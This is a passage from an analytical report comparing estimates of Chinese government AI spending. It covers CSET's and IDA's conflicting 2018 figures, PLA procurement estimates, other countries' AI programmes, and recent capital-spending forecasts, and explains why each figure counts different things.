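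All three adjustments raise the Chinese figure, and matching funds are likely to raise it most. They could make the project clearly larger than the NSF institutes. Adjusting only for lower prices in China would still leave the project at about an eighth of US federal spending on civilian AI research in 2020.

### Other national programmes

Other governments also announce multi-year totals, and these too fund different things. Canada's 2021 federal budget renewed the country's AI strategy for ten years. India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, and Singapore's digital ministry announced a national AI research plan in January 2026. The yearly averages below use approximate exchange rates from the time of each announcement.

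| Programme | Official total | Years | Average a year | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, second phase | C$443.8 million | 10, from 2021 | $35 million | Researchers, help with commercial use, computing and standards |
| India, IndiaAI Mission | 103.7 billion rupees | 5, from 2024 | $250 million | Computing power, AI models, datasets, training and finance for start-ups |
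| Singapore, National AI R&D Plan | More than S$1 billion | 2025–2030 | At least $155 million | Public AI research and research talent |

Singapore's plan most resembles the project because it mainly funds research, and it is about twice the size of the project's five-year average. India's programme is larger still, but its biggest item is computing power, which companies and start-ups can use as well as researchers. Canada's yearly average is within the range of the 2018 call, though its strategy also pays to bring AI into business.

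## Estimates of total Chinese state AI spending

In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, told an Air Force Association event that "total spending for artificial intelligence systems in China" had been $12 billion in 2017. She expected it to reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She published no method for either number, and she did not say that the money came from the government or paid for research. Acharya and Arnold found that commentators often quoted the $70 billion as Chinese public R&D spending. A July 2019 opinion piece in The Hill, for instance, compared it with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research.

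The $70 billion figure can't be right for public AI R&D, because China's central and local governments reported about $63 billion of R&D spending across all subjects in 2018. It may be closer to the total that everyone in China spends on AI systems, but nobody can check it without a method.

### CSET's estimate for 2018

Acharya and Arnold published their own estimate for CSET in December 2019. They started from the Ministry of Finance's accounts, which put central and local government spending on science and technology at 832.7 billion yuan in 2018. The ministry classed 436.7 billion of that as basic research, applied research or technical development. Acharya and Arnold estimated the share of each part of the budget that went to AI, and added a guess for defence.

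| Part of the budget | Total (billion yuan) | Assumed AI share | AI spending (billion yuan) | AI spending (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 | $90–290 million |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 | $1.6–5.4 billion |
| Defence research | Up to 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 | $0.3–2.7 billion |
| Total | | | 13.5–57.5 | $2.0–8.4 billion |

The estimate of AI's share of basic research spending is based on NSFC grants. A keyword search of a grants database found 1,268 AI-related awards from 2018, worth $118 million, or 3.1 percent of the NSFC money in the database. In the NSFC's own statistics for its main programme, AI's share was 1.2 percent, or 3.2 percent with automation included.

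The share for applied work matters far more because that budget is almost six times as large. Acharya and Arnold estimated this share from 40 calls from the National Key R&D Programs, issued between October 2018 and August 2019, which listed 594 sub-projects and 13.6 billion yuan of planned funding. A strict keyword test for AI, intelligent systems or AI methods matched 22 sub-projects, while a broader test that also accepted "smart" systems, autonomy and robotics matched 85. The calls did not give budgets for individual sub-projects, so the analysts divided each programme's money equally among its sub-projects. This gave AI 3 percent of the funding on the strict test and 13 percent on the broader one. They lowered the upper figure to 10 percent because many of the extra matches were robots or "smart" infrastructure, where much of the money probably went on hardware.

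They did not use the major projects to work out these shares. The older projects were finishing and the 2030 series had barely begun, so only a few seemed to have reported any spending in 2018. The AI project's 870 million yuan might have been an unusually large part of that year's total, so a share based on it could have overstated how much Chinese research was focused on AI. The final estimate should still include the project's money, since the Ministry of Finance's totals are meant to cover all public R&D.

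The defence row is the weakest. The ministry did not assign 308.8 billion yuan of its science total to any published line. Acharya and Arnold followed earlier scholars in treating such money as possibly military, and assumed that about 60 percent of it paid for R&D. Even the low end of their defence range is correct only if all of the undisclosed money was military, which they consider highly unlikely. They report that only 88 billion yuan of it came from the central government. If only that part was military, the defence row falls to between 0.5 and 5.3 billion yuan, and the top of the total estimate falls to about $6.4 billion.

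Acharya and Arnold offer their estimate only as an order of magnitude, a few billion dollars and at most closer to $10 billion. Their case against "tens of billions" is strong, because even $20 billion would have been almost a third of all reported public R&D spending. The evidence for choosing between $2 billion and $8 billion is much weaker, because most of the total is extrapolated from a sample of applied research equal to less than 4 percent of the budget it represents.

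CSET's base includes local spending, which is appropriate for an estimate of all Chinese state spending. However, US federal figures exclude spending by US states, so the two totals differ in scope.

### IDA's $138 million

Two months later, Colvin and colleagues published an estimate of $138 million for the same year, between a sixtieth and a fifteenth of CSET's. It consisted of $32 million from the NSFC, $24 million from the National Key R&D Programs and $82 million from the AI project. The last figure assumes that the project's 16 tasks received equal shares.

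The NSFC estimate covers grants under five funding codes that fit the US definition of AI, such as machine learning and natural language processing. These grants came to 210 million yuan across seven programmes, or 1 percent of those programmes' funding. This agrees with the bottom of CSET's range.

The two teams disagree about how much of the National Key R&D Programs' funding goes to AI. Colvin and colleagues searched 62 programmes, with awards worth 22 billion yuan, and found 61 projects with AI-related keywords. They read the descriptions and judged that only 11 were mainly about AI. Many of the others used words like "artificial intelligence" but had little or nothing to do with it, and 33 fitted other US computing categories, such as networking or data management. The 11 projects received 162 million yuan, or 0.7 percent of the total, while CSET's estimate was 3 to 13 percent.

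Colvin and colleagues also refused to extrapolate. The NSFC and the National Key R&D Programs account for only about 10 percent of the roughly $60 billion that Chinese governments spent on civilian R&D in 2018, and are among the most open parts of the system. Both teams also chose programmes that they knew funded AI, so the AI share elsewhere could be lower. For these reasons, Colvin and colleagues hold that nobody can make a credible national estimate from public data.

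Applying IDA's percentages to CSET's civilian budget shows roughly how much each disagreement matters. One percent of basic research and 0.7 percent of applied work come to about 3.3 billion yuan, or roughly $0.5 billion. CSET's civilian minimum is $1.7 billion, so the choice of what to count as AI accounts for a more than threefold gap at the low end. Colvin and colleagues' refusal to extrapolate accounts for the rest of the drop to $138 million. They would not accept the $0.5 billion as an estimate, since it relies on extrapolation.

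The $138 million is meant as a lower bound, because it leaves out AI work in robotics and other neighbouring fields, as well as everything that could not be examined. It works somewhat less well as a lower bound for a single year's spending, because money from the AI project and the National Key R&D Programs usually covers several years of work. CSET avoids this problem by taking only percentages from the funding calls and applying them to a year's actual spending.

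CSET's range is the better guide to the probable scale of Chinese public AI R&D in 2018, while IDA's figure is better for a narrow comparison with the US AI category. Quoting $138 million as China's total would seriously understate it, whereas the $70 billion figure overstates it. A consultancy, Development Solutions Europe, had made a rough count of $237 million to show European researchers where they could apply for Chinese money. That count treated all $131 million of the project's funding as AI spending.

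### Why the money is hard to count

In its section on government AI spending, China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) gives only one national figure, the 2025 budget of 1.24 trillion yuan for all science and technology. The Ministry of Finance's 2018 accounts don't list AI separately either, though they have a line for popularising science. Every estimate therefore has to build the AI share from individual programmes.

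Keywords are an unreliable way to do that, as the drop from 61 projects to 11 showed. Acharya and Arnold warn that some grants may be about AI without using any of their search terms, while several of the largest grants they found seemed to have no meaningful connection with AI.

Funding amounts may be missing even for work that is clearly about AI, as they are for the winners of the AI project's 2018 call. Notices for the National Key R&D Programs give award sizes but leave out matching funds, and the programmes' guides often don't show which sponsors are paying. Local governments appear to be among the main sponsors of some programmes, so an analyst can't cleanly separate the central government's share.

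Much research money is awarded without an open call. Luong gives the Chinese Academy of Sciences' 2023 budget as 170 billion yuan, about four times the NSFC's 42.8 billion. The academy funds its own institutes, and Colvin and colleagues did not count this kind of stable funding. State key laboratories, which the government supports over long periods, received $925 million in 2019 from two ministries and the academy. Acharya and Arnold found AI terms in the names or descriptions of fewer than 10 percent of 230 such laboratories. If AI laboratories' share of the funding was also below 10 percent, they received less than about $93 million.

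Support for companies is even harder to classify. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Berlin-based China research institute MERICS, several local governments issue "compute vouchers" that cover part of the cost of training AI models. An organisation can receive 1 to 10 million yuan a year, depending on the city. A voucher may pay for research or help a company run a finished product. Luong describes another scheme in which the central government offered more than 10 billion yuan between 2021 and 2025 to small companies in strategic industries, only some of which work on AI.

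State ownership also makes it hard to decide what counts as state spending. A subsidiary of a state electronics group owns 36 percent of Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras and facial recognition systems. One could count all of Hikvision's AI research as state spending, or 36 percent of it, or none. Colvin and colleagues could find no defensible fraction for such companies, so they treated them all as businesses. Counting their research as state spending would make the Chinese total much larger, and no American figure would be truly comparable.

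These omissions affect the two estimates differently. Core funding for institutes and laboratories should already be in the totals that CSET started from, so adding it to CSET's result would count it twice. It could be added to IDA's lower bound if anyone could measure how much of it goes to AI. Neither estimate includes research that state firms pay for out of their own revenue.

### Military AI spending

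Secrecy makes the defence estimates the least certain. *Harnessed Lightning*, an October 2021 report from CSET, bases its estimate on purchases by the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the state firms that supply it. The researchers collected 18,354 public equipment contracts from April to November 2020 and searched their titles for 14 terms, including "intelligent", "unmanned" and "learning". They found 523 matches and discarded 180, some of which were for military education or ordinary factory machinery. The remaining 343 contracts, for AI or autonomous systems, made up 1.9 percent of the contracts collected.

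The PLA's equipment budget was about $86 billion a year. CSET took 1.9 percent of that and concluded that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. It describes this as a minimum, since the most expensive AI projects are likely to be secret.

The $1.6 billion estimate applies AI's share of the number of contracts to a budget in dollars. The 205 visible AI contracts with a published price averaged $240,000. At that average, all 343 would come to about $82 million over the eight months. The other $1.5 billion or so depends on AI having at least the same share of the unseen budget. That budget also covers ships, aircraft and missiles, where the AI share could be lower, so $1.6 billion is plausible but can't be treated as a minimum.

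CSET puts military AI spending in the low billions of dollars, a range that runs from an estimate of equipment purchases in 2020 to Acharya and Arnold's $2.7 billion ceiling for defence research in 2018. Because a country can pay for both equipment and research, the true total could be above this range even if both figures are correct.

CSET also judged Chinese spending to be about equal to the US military's. Analysts estimated US military spending in 2020 at $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for AI, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. Because 35 percent of the Chinese AI contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, the combined US total of $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion is a closer comparison, and it would probably put the United States ahead.

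More recent studies of PLA contracts help explain where the money goes, but they do not update the $1.6 billion figure. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that 11 of the top 15 AI contract winners were state firms or research institutes with defence ties. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes another CSET review, which covers three years of requests for systems such as drone swarms and deepfake tools.

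### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer totals are often much larger, mainly because they count other things. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the US security intelligence company Recorded Future, covers research. Tech Wire Asia (2025) reports a Bank of America forecast of capital spending (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment). China Banking News cites researchers led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University, who forecast company investment. Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) covers data centres.

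| Source | Period | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future | A typical recent year | "Several billion" dollars | Central government AI R&D |
| Bank of America, in Tech Wire Asia | 2025, forecast | Up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) | The government's part of AI capital spending |
| Zhang Yu's team, in China Banking News | 2025, forecast | 490 billion yuan (about $68 billion) | AI investment by technology companies and the three big telecoms operators |
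| Bloomberg Law | Five years, from 2026 | About 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) | Building data centres |

Only Recorded Future updates CSET's estimate for 2018, and its analysts have low confidence in the result. They used NSFC spending on AI and automation up to 2024, the budgets of three AI-focused institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the AI project's four calls and funding for state key laboratories. The published amounts are small. The Education Ministry and the academy, which supervise nearly half of the state key laboratories, budgeted 2.4 billion yuan for them. If every laboratory received the same amount, about $95 million of that would go to information and communications technology, a much wider field than AI. Most of the "several billion" must therefore come from other channels, which Recorded Future covers in a separate assessment for subscribers.

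The company considers the result roughly similar to US federal spending on civilian AI research, which it puts at $2.8 billion for fiscal 2025, though it thinks the US probably spends more. It also writes that the US lead could be as much as several billion dollars a year. A gap that large is hard to reconcile with the $2.8 billion figure and makes more sense if the comparison is with the $7.3 billion it gives for US civilian research on AI and information technology together.

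CSET and Recorded Future both estimate spending at "a few" or "several" billion dollars, but CSET included local governments and defence, while Recorded Future counted only the central government. The similar figures therefore do not show that spending stayed flat. Recorded Future's analysts saw signs that central spending fell until about 2023, which they link partly to the pandemic, and that interest had revived by early 2025. For guidance funds, they averaged existing data that ended in 2023. Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* also gives an AI share of guidance fund capital only up to 2023.

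Bank of America's $56 billion is the figure most likely to be misused as the $70 billion figure was. It is a forecast of capital spending, so comparing it with a research budget would repeat the earlier mistake. It would equal about a third of China's 2025 science and technology budget, which suggests that much of the money would have to come from elsewhere. According to The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* (2025), the bank expected public and private AI capital spending to total as much as 700 billion yuan, a fifth of the annual sum that the consultancy Bain expects in the United States.

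Adding the Renmin forecast to the government's 400 billion yuan would give 890 billion, well above the bank's own total, so the two forecasts must overlap or define AI investment differently. The telecoms operators are one possible overlap, because the state controls them. Recorded Future also mentions at least 1 trillion yuan over five years from the state-owned Bank of China to support the AI industry. The bank expects repayment of any part of that it lends, and some of the money could finance the same data centres.

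Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that government agencies were drafting the 2 trillion yuan plan and that state firms such as China Mobile would run most of the data centres. The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026) adds that government debt would help pay for it. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traces the figure to January 2025, when officials launched guidelines for national data infrastructure and projected that the work would "drive" about 2 trillion yuan of total investment over five years. The draft may contain new commitments, such as a reported requirement for at least 80 percent domestic technology. But the original figure was a projection of investment from all sources, and the state's share is unknown.

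The plan averages about $60 billion a year. Trivium China compares that with the $760 billion that the largest US cloud companies were set to invest in 2026. The US figure is private investment, so the comparison shows the two countries' investment in computing and does not measure what either government spends on AI research.
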